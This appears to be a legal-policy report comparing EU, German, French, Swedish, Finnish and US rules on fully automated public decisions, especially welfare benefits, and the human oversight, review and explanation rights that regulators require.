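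Annex III omits much of ordinary administration. It has no general entry for tax assessments, parking fines or building permits. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amending law known as the AI omnibus, confirms this. It cites tools that score applications for public permits and licences as an example of systems that are not high-risk but in which bias can arise, and states that such bias can shut groups out of public services.

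The Act also covers only AI. It defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, and a recital excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging was a fixed calculation, so the Act probably would not have covered it. Some systems that use coded rules can still count as AI, however, because the European Union's omnibus lists expert systems among the types of AI that official assessors may have to check. Article 22 of the GDPR does not depend on whether a system counts as AI.

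A system with a listed use can still avoid the high-risk label if its provider concludes that it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk. The provider is whoever develops the system or markets it under its own name. Software that sorts the tenant's documents into folders might qualify for this exemption. A system that profiles people never qualifies, so a fraud score would stay in the high-risk group. The omnibus shortened the registration form for exempted systems, but the provider must still document its reasoning and show it to the national regulator on request. The Commission is still working on how to classify systems, and the law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission's draft guidelines coincided with the final text of the omnibus.

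### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. These people must, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, and stay aware of automation bias, a term the article uses. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", and to stop the system safely.

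For the software that handles the tenant's claim, this probably means that an official can open her file, see why the system flagged it, change the result and halt the nightly run if hundreds of strange refusals appear. The provider has to build in these functions, but whether officials use them depends on the authority.

Article 26 requires the public authority, which the Act calls the deployer, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. On paper, this answers several of the complaints about nominal review. Polish advisers whose managers forbade overrides would not have had the authority that Article 26 requires. The article does not mention time, but an official with two minutes per file arguably lacks support. The public authority must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it suspects a serious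 risk, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. If a claimant objects after a year, the logs may be gone unless another law requires the office to keep them longer.

The omnibus weakened a related duty in Article 4, which originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff. Organisations now have to take measures to support AI literacy, and the European Union added that they need not guarantee any particular level in any individual. Article 26 is stricter and still requires overseers to be competent.

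A public body must also assess the impact on fundamental rights under Article 27 before first using most Annex III systems. It must describe how and how often it will use the system, who may suffer harm, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how to complain. It must then notify the regulator of the results, but it does not need permission to proceed. The omnibus lets authorities reuse parts of the data protection assessment that the GDPR already requires, which saves work but also makes it easier to copy old text without a fresh assessment.

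Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an authority bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The authority must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, this right also covers decisions that are not fully automated. If an official refuses the tenant after reading a risk score, the tenant can ask what part the score played.

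### Whether any of this forbids full automation

With one exception, these articles require that people be able to oversee a system, not that a person approve each decision. Article 26 obliges authorities to inform people about listed systems that "make decisions or assist in making decisions" about them. Because this rule covers systems that make decisions themselves, the legislature probably did not intend to require an official's approval for each one.

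The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Article 14 forbids the user to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement in policing, migration and border control. Lawmakers could have required prior approval for decisions on benefits or visas too, but did not.

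The article probably does not require an official to see every case, because it sets out what overseers must be able to do and lets the measures vary with the risk and the system's autonomy. In many benefit systems, sampling, alerts for unusual cases and a working stop button would probably be enough. Review on request alone probably would not, because the Act calls for somebody to watch the system while it runs. An opponent of automation could argue that nobody can exercise the power to override the output "in any particular situation" over a case they never see. This argument has some force. If a system sends out 10,000 refusals overnight and two officials glance at the totals, they can hardly be said to oversee it effectively.

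An authority that complies with the AI Act must still comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, because the European Union restated in the omnibus that the Act leaves the GDPR essentially unaffected. So a fully automated refusal of the tenant's claim needs a law that authorises it and gives her a right to human review. If the software is a high-risk AI system, the authority must also have trained people supervise it. Even then, no official has to consider her case before she loses the money.

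### Deadlines after the omnibus

Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council postponed them because technical standards and the national enforcement bodies were behind schedule. The omnibus that made this change entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. The dates below come from its text and, for the large EU databases, from the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

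| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III uses, including benefits, visas and asylum |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems for public authorities that were already on the market or in use when the duties began |
| 31 December 2030 | Deadline for AI components of the large-scale EU IT systems listed in Annex X, which serve borders, visas and asylum |

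The third row matters most for existing welfare software. As a rule, an older system comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly. However, older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. An office that introduces a benefit-scoring system in November 2027 therefore has two years and eight months longer to comply than one that introduces a new design a few weeks later.

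Buying late may not end the grace period. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a note from the Spanish law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that under the EU's recital the relevant date is when the first unit of the same type and model reached the market, not when each unit was bought. A council could apparently install an unchanged 2026 product in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. This is practical, since redesigning every old system at once would be expensive, but it gives authorities a reason to prefer old software in exactly the fields that the Act classifies as high-risk.

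The omnibus postponed three sections of the AI Act's third chapter. The right to an explanation in Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify them are among those postponed. An authority that receives a request in 2026 will probably answer that no system is legally high-risk yet. The GDPR's Article 22 and its right to an explanation apply in the meantime.

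### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR in a separate bill, the Digital Omnibus. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the bill would change Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into rules on when such decisions are allowed. It would also clarify the contract exception, so that a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision.

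The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* describes the Commission's general aim as simplifying digital law, cutting administrative work and making European organisations more competitive. A reasonable argument for the clarification is that the strictest reading would make the exception useless. A bank could always hire a clerk to read loan applications, so automation would never be "necessary".

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued a joint opinion on the proposal with the EDPS in February 2026. The legal news site Lexgo reports that they are concerned the new wording could weaken the ban. They want the text to keep a prohibition in principle with defined exceptions, and to state that individuals can still invoke Article 22 themselves. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* notes that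 they rely on the Court of Justice's interpretation, meaning its SCHUFA judgment. In their press release, EDPB and EDPS (2026) welcomed the bill's steps towards harmonisation and legal certainty, but their strongest criticism was of its narrower definition of personal data. *Digital Omnibus* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, called the opinion "another major blow" to the Commission's plans.

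The bill was still before Parliament and the Council when the authorities replied, and the AI omnibus that the two institutions adopted in the summer did not change Article 22. The contract clause would make little difference to benefit offices, but the change from a prohibition to a list of permitted cases could matter more. Courts tend to read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, so a government defending a vaguely worded automation statute would prefer to argue that it had met the conditions of a permission.

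## Germany, France, Sweden and Finland: where full automation is lawful

Under the GDPR, a government that wants software alone to refuse a benefit needs a law that authorises this and protects the person affected. Germany, France, Sweden and Finland all have general laws on automated decisions, ranging from a few words in Sweden to a whole chapter in Finland. Germany's general rule and the Finnish law leave decisions that need judgement to officials. France puts more weight on whether the authority can explain its program, and the Swedish clause sets no limit of its own.

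### Germany: two kinds of judgement

Section 35a of Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision if another legal provision permits it and there is "weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum" (neither discretion nor a margin of judgement), in the wording given in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*. The section has applied since 1 January 2017 and, according to Ludwigs and Velling, was introduced with a law modernising tax procedure.

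German lawyers distinguish discretion from a margin of judgement. An official has discretion when the facts are settled and the law still leaves a choice, for instance whether to order a landlord to repair a staircase or only to warn him. A margin of judgement arises earlier, when the authority decides whether an open term in the statute applies and the courts accept its assessment within limits, as they do with exam marks. This category is narrow, because German courts decide for themselves whether most open terms apply.

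Under Section 35a, an authority needs a second law before it can fully automate a decision. One example is *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, which covers the fee that households pay for public broadcasting. It allows the regional broadcaster to fully automate its fee decisions and repeats both of Section 35a's exclusions.

Tax and social benefits have their own rules. Guckelberger (2024), in *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen*, explains that both allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. The office chooses whether to automate. Under the tax code, a taxpayer can supply such a reason herself by filling in a field on the return for information that does not fit the standard boxes. An official must then deal with what she wrote. A similar field on a benefit form would help the tenant who applied late because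 she was in hospital.

Germany's parliament amended the Administrative Procedure Act in July 2026 but apparently left section 35a unchanged. The amending law, *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), is meant to cut bureaucracy. In the January bill of the same name (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), the changes to the procedure Act mainly concerned early public consultation about large projects. A later paper (Bundesrat, 2026) lists more changes, but none between sections 26 and 37.

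The bill cites a government aim of drafting laws that permit automation. In the long run this could matter more than a new section 35a, because parliament can make a decision suitable for software by removing discretion from the underlying statute. If housing benefit law set an eight-week limit for late claims supported by a hospital letter, the office could lawfully automate those decisions, but no official could make an exception for a tenant who was nine weeks late.

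Most German states have copied section 35a, Guckelberger notes, but Bavaria may go further. A 2026 bill in the state parliament would let authorities issue administrative decisions entirely by automatic means, without requiring a separate legal basis or excluding discretionary decisions. If it became law in that form, the limits would have to come from elsewhere, such as the GDPR's safeguards and an authority's ordinary duty to use its discretion. A program that refuses every late claim arguably breaches that duty, since it allows no exceptions.

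### France: an algorithm the authority can explain

Since 2016, France's code on relations between the public and the administration has included rules on algorithmic decisions (Bussani, Ferrari Zumbini and Infantino, *The Law of the Algorithmic State in Central and Eastern Europe*, 2025). The rules cover both fully automated decisions and those in which an algorithm played only a part. The authority must state in the decision that it used an algorithm. If the person asks, it must also tell her how far the algorithm contributed to the result, which data it used and where they came from, which parameters it applied to her and with what weight, and what operations it carried out. A tenant could learn, for example, that the algorithm had counted a second adult's income, and which register had supplied that adult's name.

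A 2018 French data protection law allowed authorities to base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. The Constitutional Council, which reviews statutes, upheld this in decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018 because of the conditions attached. The algorithm may not use sensitive data such as health records, and a person must decide any administrative appeal. If the authority cannot disclose how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not use that algorithm as the sole basis of a decision.

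The authority must also keep control of the algorithm and its development, so that it can explain in detail how the algorithm was applied to the person. The Council concluded that an authority may not base an individual decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules, unless the authority controls and validates the changes.

The ban affects fewer systems than it might seem to. If a developer freezes a statistical model after training, the model does not revise its rules in use, so it could pass this test, although a complex one might still fail the duty to explain. The ban also concerns only the *sole* basis of a decision. An authority could use a self-revising risk model like the Dutch one to select files, provided that officials really decided the cases.

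None of the French conditions mentions discretion. An authority could in principle write down how it will use its discretion, turn that policy into code and explain the code to anyone who asks. General administrative law then determines whether it has used its discretion properly.

### Sweden: a general permission and the Trelleborg case

Section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since July 2018, allows decisions by one official, by several jointly, or by automated means. Unlike section 35a in Germany, it does not exclude discretionary decisions or require a second law for each field. Authorities still have to investigate each case adequately and give reasons, so a badly designed system may well be unlawful, but section 28 does not specify which decisions they must leave to a person.

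Nešpor, Jareš and Klimentová (2026), in *AI and Public Administration*, name Sweden and Estonia as countries that already run fully automated systems in particular fields. They accept full automation only under strict conditions, including a clear legal basis that sets out the scope of the automation and the criteria for the decisions. Section 28 alone sets out neither. The criteria have to come from the law on the particular benefit or permit, and each authority largely decides the scope itself.

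Trelleborg, a municipality on Sweden's south coast, became the best-known example when it automated decisions on social assistance, the last-resort benefit for people who cannot support themselves. The software mainly handled renewal applications from people whose situation a caseworker had already examined. It compared the details in the applicant's online form with other registers, calculated the benefit and issued a decision.

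Calculating Swedish social assistance is largely arithmetic, because a national norm sets standard amounts for food, clothing and other everyday costs. Swedish law also promises a reasonable standard of living, and officials have to judge further costs, such as dental treatment, by each applicant's needs. Software can handle applications for the standard amounts alone, but an official must review the case of anyone with further costs, even if their application the month before raised no questions.

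The dispute in Trelleborg was largely about access to the program's source code, which a journalist had requested. An administrative court of appeal held that the code was an official document under Sweden's right of public access. With the code, a journalist or trade union can check how the program treats everybody, including people who never thought of complaining, whereas under the French duty to explain, an applicant can find out how the program treated her. Most applicants, however, can't use the code unless someone else reads it for them.

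Court cases of this kind are unusual. According to a 2024 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers, courts in the Nordic and Baltic countries are largely absent from the control of digital administration, and the Nordic ombudsmen seem to take the lead. Even the Trelleborg ruling concerned access to a document, not whether anyone's benefit was correct.

### Finland: fixed rules, and a person for the objections

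Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, says that the deputy parliamentary ombudsman and the Chancellor of Justice had found that automated procedures at the Tax Administration and at Kela, the social insurance institution, lacked the necessary legal basis. Parliament responded by adding a chapter to the Administrative Procedure Act. The chapter has been in force since 1 May 2023, and systems already in use had 18 months to comply with its rules on objections and notice.

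*Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (2023), published in Finland's statute book, Suomen säädöskokoelma, lets an authority decide a matter automatically if nothing in it requires case-by-case consideration ("tapauskohtaista harkintaa"), or if an official or another person handling the case has already assessed the parts that do. An official could therefore read the tenant's hospital letter, record that she had a good reason for applying late, and leave the software to calculate and issue the award without a further check.

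In Finland, the software must follow processing rules that the authority has drawn up in advance from the applicable law. Hirvonen (2023) describes the scope as limited to "rule-based" automation. A model that works out its own criteria from past cases would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, says it does not use learning AI to make automated decisions.

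Old-age pensions fit these rules well. Varma, a pension insurer, states in *Automated decision-making* that it automates decisions on applications for old-age and partial old-age pensions. A date of birth and an earnings record are usually enough to decide such an application, and few people dispute either. Varma does not list disability pensions among its automated decisions. Those require someone to assess what an illness prevents the applicant from doing.

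The person must be able to object free of charge to every part of an automated decision, unless it grants what she asked for and affects nobody else. Under the general rule, the authority may not decide her objection automatically, so she gets the human review that the Court of Justice expects national law to provide. The decision must also state that it was automated, so she should at least know that no official has looked at her case.

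That statement comes with a reference to the document in which the authority decided to introduce the automation. *Automated decision-making*, from the Legal Register Centre (Oikeusrekisterikeskus), explains that the centre adopts a separate document for each type of matter, setting out its grounds and the laws that apply. Someone must still answer for the program when no official decides the individual case, and these documents help to show who. The Nordic researchers single out Finland as advanced in dealing with this problem.

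The rule that a person decides objections has exceptions. Finnish Customs has used automated decision-making on requests for administrative review since 1 January 2024, under an amendment to the Customs Act, so some importers may have both the original decision and their objection to it decided by a program. The government's bill to the Eduskunta, *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle automaattista päätöksentekoa verotus- ja tulliasioissa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi*, also proposed departures from the general rules in tax matters, while keeping the basic conditions for automating a decision.

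### A lodger or a partner

These laws largely share the idea that software may apply a rule when the law fixes the outcome, but officials should make the judgements that the law leaves open. Finland's statute and Germany's section 35a contain this principle, while in Sweden and France it follows more loosely from other duties. This approach works well for an old-age pension or a broadcasting fee, but is less reliable when people dispute the facts, even if the rule is fixed.

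The tenant's claim involves such a disagreement because her tenancy lists a second name. Suppose the formula counts a partner's income but ignores a lodger's. If the man in the second bedroom is her lodger, she gets €450 a month, and if he is her partner, she gets nothing. The official has no choice under the law in either case. But somebody has to find out which he is, perhaps by asking who buys the food and whether they share a bank account, and she and the man may give different answers.

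Section 35a would not necessarily require an official to decide whether two people are "living together as a couple". The term is open, but a German court would normally decide for itself whether it applied, so the authority has no margin of judgement in the legal sense. It also has no discretion. If another law authorised automation, a program could lawfully decide the question even if it had no good way of finding the answer.

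German law partly makes up for this with another duty. A text from the Landtag Baden-Württemberg, another state parliament, requires an authority that automates its decisions to consider facts a person reports if they matter to her case and the automatic procedure would not discover them. If the tenant writes that the man is her lodger, the authority cannot ignore it. The duty helps her only if the form gives her somewhere to write this and she knows that it matters.

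| Rule | What brings in an official | What probably happens to the tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 35a | Discretion or a margin of judgement | Software may decide, if another law permits it |
| Germany, tax and social benefit rules | A reason to handle the individual case | An official decides, if the system registers the dispute |
| France | An administrative appeal | Software may refuse her; she can ask which data it used, and a person decides her appeal |
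| Sweden, section 28 | Nothing in the section itself | It depends on how the authority meets its duty to investigate |
| Finland | Circumstances that need case-by-case consideration | An official assesses the relationship; software may then finish the claim |

The Finnish wording handles the case best because its test is what the matter requires, which can cover disputed facts as well as discretion. Traficom applies it this way, passing a matter to an official if it needs further investigation. But someone still has to program the system to recognise a dispute. If the code treats any two adults at one address as a couple, the system will find no dispute in the tenant's case and decide it automatically.

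Suppose such a program refuses 1,000 claims, and in 900 of them the two adults are couples. The other 100 claimants are tenants with lodgers, who wrongly lose their benefit. If 20 of them object, a person can correct those 20 refusals, but the other 80 stand. The Finnish requirement to base processing rules on the applicable law should rule out code that checks only the address, because the law in this example depends on the adults' relationship. But somebody has to compare the code with the law, which is a good reason to let outsiders see the code.

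Parliament could also avoid the dispute by counting the income of every adult in the home. Software could then decide from the population and tax registers alone, without an official's judgment. But a tenant who took in a lodger to help with the rent could lose her benefit because the lodger had a good job.

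## The United States: federal rules, state laws and the courts

The United States has no general statute on automated government decisions like Article 22 of the GDPR or the Finnish chapter. Someone whose benefit is stopped by a computer program relies mostly on the Constitution, which bars federal and state governments from taking a person's property "without due process of law". In the 1970s, the Supreme Court worked out what that means for benefit payments, and its answer is the same whether a clerk or a computer stopped the money.

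### A hearing before the money stops

In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York City had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their payments, rather than afterwards as it had been doing. The recipient must get timely notice with reasons, and a chance to present her case in person and question the witnesses against her. The person deciding must be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and give reasons. The Court was mainly concerned that a family with no other income could not survive the wait for an appeal.

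No program can hold the hearing that *Goldberg* requires, but the city only has to offer one, so the ruling does not ban fully automated terminations. If a program sends a clear notice and the recipient does not respond, her payments can stop without an official looking at her file. *Goldberg* therefore guarantees review on request. This protection is stronger than the GDPR's, because a recipient who objects in time keeps receiving payments until somebody has heard her.

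Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court held that the government could stop a man's disability benefits before giving him a hearing. He had been able to answer in writing, and he could have a full hearing later, with back pay if he won. The Court thought that disability benefits, which do not depend on financial need, were less urgent than welfare, and that medical reports were easier to judge on paper than a witness's honesty.

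*Mathews* also set out the test that courts still use. They weigh the person's interest in the benefit, the government's interest (including the burden of extra procedure), and the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take the benefit away. They also consider how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce that risk.

Both cases involved people who were already receiving benefits. The Supreme Court has never directly decided whether first-time applicants have the same protection, although several federal appeals courts have held that they do. In the United States, the tenant who applied late after her hospital stay would therefore have a less certain claim to this protection than a neighbour whose existing benefit the office wants to end.

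### Applying the test to an automated cut

Suppose a state runs a program that compares benefit files with wage records and each month selects 10,000 families whose $600 monthly payment should end. A family that wrongly loses its payment gets it back after three months of appeals, but goes without $1,800 in the meantime. These families are poor, so their interest is close to the one in *Goldberg*.

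Suppose a lawyer for the families asks the court to require a phone call from a caseworker before each termination. Each call would cost the state $25, and the calls would catch half of the errors.

| | Program wrong in 10% of cases | Program wrong in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Families wrongly selected | 1,000 | 100 |
| Cost of calling all 10,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Families the calls protect | 500 | 50 |
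| Benefits those families keep | $900,000 | $90,000 |

No court would decide the case on this arithmetic alone. The Supreme Court said in *Mathews* that cost by itself does not decide the question, and a family that loses $1,800 can lose its home. But the outcome depends heavily on the error rate, which the state can measure and the families usually can't. A mother who knows that the program was wrong about her has no easy way to learn whether it was wrong in the other 9,999 cases.

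Automation also makes some safeguards very cheap. Once the code is written, a letter that names the employer and the wage figure behind the termination costs little more than one that says "you are no longer eligible". A court that applies the *Mathews* factors should therefore be more willing to require a specific notice than a call from a caseworker. The letter also has to reach people, and the fraud notices from Michigan's MiDAS system often did not.

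### Three formulas in court

Courts have applied these ideas to several government formulas. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, adults with developmental disabilities challenged how Idaho set their individual care budgets under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, whose Idaho branch brought the case, the state at first refused to disclose its formula, calling it a trade secret. The state had based the formula on past records, after discarding about two-thirds of them because of errors and gaps. In 2016 a federal judge held that the tool was so unreliable that it took people's care away arbitrarily, and that they lacked a fair way to contest the result. He ordered changes, including regular testing of the tool and better information for people who wanted to challenge their budgets.

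In the Arkansas case, nurses had used their own judgement to set how many hours of home care a disabled person received. In 2016 the state replaced their judgement with a formula that sorted people into tiers based on their answers to a long questionnaire. Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. A nurse still visited and asked the questions but could not change the hours. The litigation also exposed a coding error that miscounted the needs of people with cerebral palsy, which a visiting nurse could not have noticed.

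In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's supreme court upheld an order blocking the formula because the department had introduced it without properly notifying the public and inviting comments, as Arkansas law requires for new rules. The court did not decide whether the formula was fair or accurate, so the state could in principle have adopted the same formula after a proper consultation.

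Houston's school district rated teachers with a private company's software, which used pupils' test results to estimate how much each teacher had contributed. A teacher could lose her job because of a poor score. The company kept its method secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores, and correcting one teacher's score could change others' scores. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go forward because they had no meaningful way to check the scores, but he rejected their argument that using such scores was irrational. He suggested that the district might have to give up the policy, but that the company could keep its method secret. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers because of scores they could not verify.

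None of these courts required an official to make each decision. The Idaho judge wanted a sound formula and an appeal that people could use, the Arkansas court wanted a public procedure for adopting the rule, and the Houston judge wanted scores that a teacher could check. Two of the rulings come from federal trial courts, one of which never reached a final judgment on the claim, and the third rests on Arkansas law, so courts elsewhere can decline to follow them. Still, all three stopped or changed a formula for everyone it affected, whereas Australia's appeals tribunal rejected income averaging only one case at a time.

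### What the federal memorandum requires

Federal agencies also follow instructions from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Its director, Vought (2025), set out the current rules on AI in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, usually called M-25-21.

The memorandum's strictest rules cover "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as a person's rights, safety or access to government services. It presumes that a long list of uses are high-impact. For benefits, these include deciding applications, checking continued eligibility, detecting fraud and imposing penalties. Adding a human reviewer does not automatically remove a system from the category.

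For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system, assess its impact, monitor it, train the staff who operate it and invite feedback. It must also ensure human oversight "suitable for high-impact use cases" and, when practicable, build in a fail-safe. It must offer the people affected timely human review and a chance to appeal "when appropriate". An agency could meet these requirements with supervision and review on request. They do not require an official to approve a refusal before it takes effect.

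The memorandum also has large gaps. Its definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so a federal system like Robodebt would probably fall outside it, as it would under the EU's AI Act. The memorandum covers only federal agencies' own use of AI, but state agencies run unemployment insurance, Medicaid and food aid from day to day. Limited pilot programmes are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. Vought states that the memorandum creates no rights for the public, so if an agency skipped a required step, a claimant would have to base a lawsuit on the Constitution or a statute.

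### What changed from the 2024 version

M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The White House (2025) said the change would remove "unnecessary bureaucratic restrictions". *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that the two versions are nevertheless much the same.

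| Safeguard | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and impact assessment before use | Required | Required |
| Human oversight | Agency must identify decisions that AI may not make without additional oversight | Oversight must be suitable for the use |
| Human review after an objection | Required where practicable | Required when appropriate |
| Telling people that AI led to an adverse decision | Required | Not among the minimum practices |
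| Choosing a human instead of the AI | Required where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Testing whether the AI performs worse for some demographic groups | Required | No separate test; impact assessment covers unlawful discrimination |
| Publishing waivers | Required | Required |

Brookings is right about oversight inside agencies, which kept their chief AI officers, testing and assessments. More has changed for the people affected by agency decisions. Under the 2024 rules, someone refused a federal benefit because of an AI system's output would normally have learned that AI was involved. Due process still entitles many such people to the reasons for the decision, but a letter can give a reason ("your reported income is too high") without mentioning that a model estimated the income. The recipient may then never think to question the model.

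The right to opt out was limited. Agencies did not have to offer it when they used AI solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, and a chief AI officer could waive it if it caused the agency undue hardship. Losing it probably made little difference to people whom a fraud model had flagged. In a smaller change, OMB's 2025 text on staff training refers only to managing the risks of the AI's output, whereas its 2024 text explicitly named automation bias.

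### Reclassified systems and rare waivers

Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to comply with M-25-21, and had to stop using any high-impact system that did not comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that the requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. The 2024 memorandum already required public disclosure of waivers, although Brookings describes it as new.

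When the deadline passed, the trade news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found that most agencies' inventories, the public lists of their AI uses, did not mention waivers. The Department of Energy was one of the few with a waiver in use. It excused the lack of an independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the department had not classified the tool as high-impact.

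Waivers are probably rare because it is easier for an agency to decide that a system is not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this with two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it with a records management system. These reclassifications may well be correct, since an office assistant seldom makes decisions about people. But a waiver requires a written risk assessment and annual renewal, while a reclassified system no longer has to meet any of the minimum practices.

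The rules did have some effect. FedScoop reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact systems it uses and stopped using four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended every use that did not meet the requirements. The State Department's two remaining high-impact entries contained no information about an appeal process. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had neither answered nor published an update. Homeland Security had been in a partial shutdown for more than 50 days. It uses a facial recognition app called Mobile Fortify to identify people during law enforcement operations.

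Agencies also differ greatly in how much they classify as high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, the category made up 59% of the 2025 inventory at Veterans Affairs, 36% at Justice and 23% at Homeland Security, while the Department of Health and Human Services included two of its nearly 450 uses. Some of the variation must come from the agencies' work, because a hospital system has more dangerous uses than a research funder. But the health department had also removed from the stricter group the few uses it marked for extra care a year earlier. One of them analyses data about the parents or guardians of children separated from their families.

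The inventories are therefore better evidence of how agencies label their systems than of how well people oversee them. They are also growing quickly. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* counts about 3,600 uses across the government, though part of the increase came from NASA starting to report research projects it had left out.

### When an official's review counts

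M-25-21 was still in force in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, explained how to apply it to hiring. OPM wanted agencies to use more AI and to cut the average time to hire to 80 days. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reports that OPM thought AI that helps evaluate applicants would probably not count as high-impact.

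According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, however, OPM does not accept that human review alone lowers the risk. The AI's output is not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reads the underlying record and decides from it. If the official only approves the output, it counts as a principal basis and the full set of safeguards applies.

This is a useful definition of nominal review, and it could apply to benefits as well as hiring. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice similarly considered whether the decision maker "draws strongly" on a score. Suppose 400 people apply for a post and a program summarises each application. An official would need about 67 hours to spend ten minutes on every application, but a little over three hours to read only the summaries at 30 seconds each. Under OPM's test, an official who read only the summaries would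 have ratified the program's output, yet most of the time that AI could save comes from reading only the summaries.

The test is weak because agencies apply it to themselves. If an agency finds that a use is not high-impact, an official documents the finding and sends it to the agency's own chief AI officer.

### State laws

State law matters most for many benefit claimants because state offices handle their claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) notes that a few states have set up procedures for deciding whether and how to use certain AI systems. It argues that too many leaders start planning how to use AI before asking whether they should.

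New York went further than most states with its LOADinG Act (Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government), which the governor signed in December 2024. The version signed then barred state agencies from using automated decision-making to deliver public assistance, or in ways that materially affect people's rights or welfare, without continuing and meaningful human review. Reviewers had to understand the system, be trained in it, and have the authority to approve, deny or change its decisions.

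This definition covers most of what Poland's employment advisers lacked, although it does not mention time. An official who oversees the process and can change its decisions might satisfy it without seeing every case, so it may not require prior approval. The legislature amended the act early in 2025, in a bill on disclosing the tools agencies use for employment decisions and keeping a state inventory of AI. The 2024 wording is still good evidence of what lawmakers originally wanted, but a claimant may no longer be able to rely on all of it.

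Montana passed a shorter rule in 2025 that requires a human in a responsible position to review any decision or recommendation from a state or local government AI system that could affect a person's rights, duties or privileges. This comes closer to requiring human involvement in every case, though a busy office could still formally comply by having someone click through a list of decisions without examining them.

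The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, covers government as well as business but gives people less control over decisions. Agencies must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and may not use AI for social scoring, which means rating people on their general behaviour and treating them worse for it. The law does not give someone refused a benefit the right to a human decision, so they have to rely on due process and the benefit programme's appeal rules.

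### Fewer staff and a million hours

These rules call for trained people to oversee AI, but agencies have been losing staff and looking for work to automate. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and buys goods and services for other agencies, has the best-known target. Washington Technology's *GSA No. 2 talks ‘million hours challenge,’ scaling agency AI efforts* (2026) reports from an April interview with GSA deputy administrator Michael Lynch that the agency is working to save and automate one million hours of its workload.

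Some accounts give this as an annual figure. Savage Minds' *Ready or Not, AI Government is Already Here*, a newsletter article, describes a plan to automate a million hours of work a year after GSA had cut nearly 40% of its staff since October 2024. A million hours is a year's work for about 480 full-time employees, at 40 hours a week for 52 weeks.

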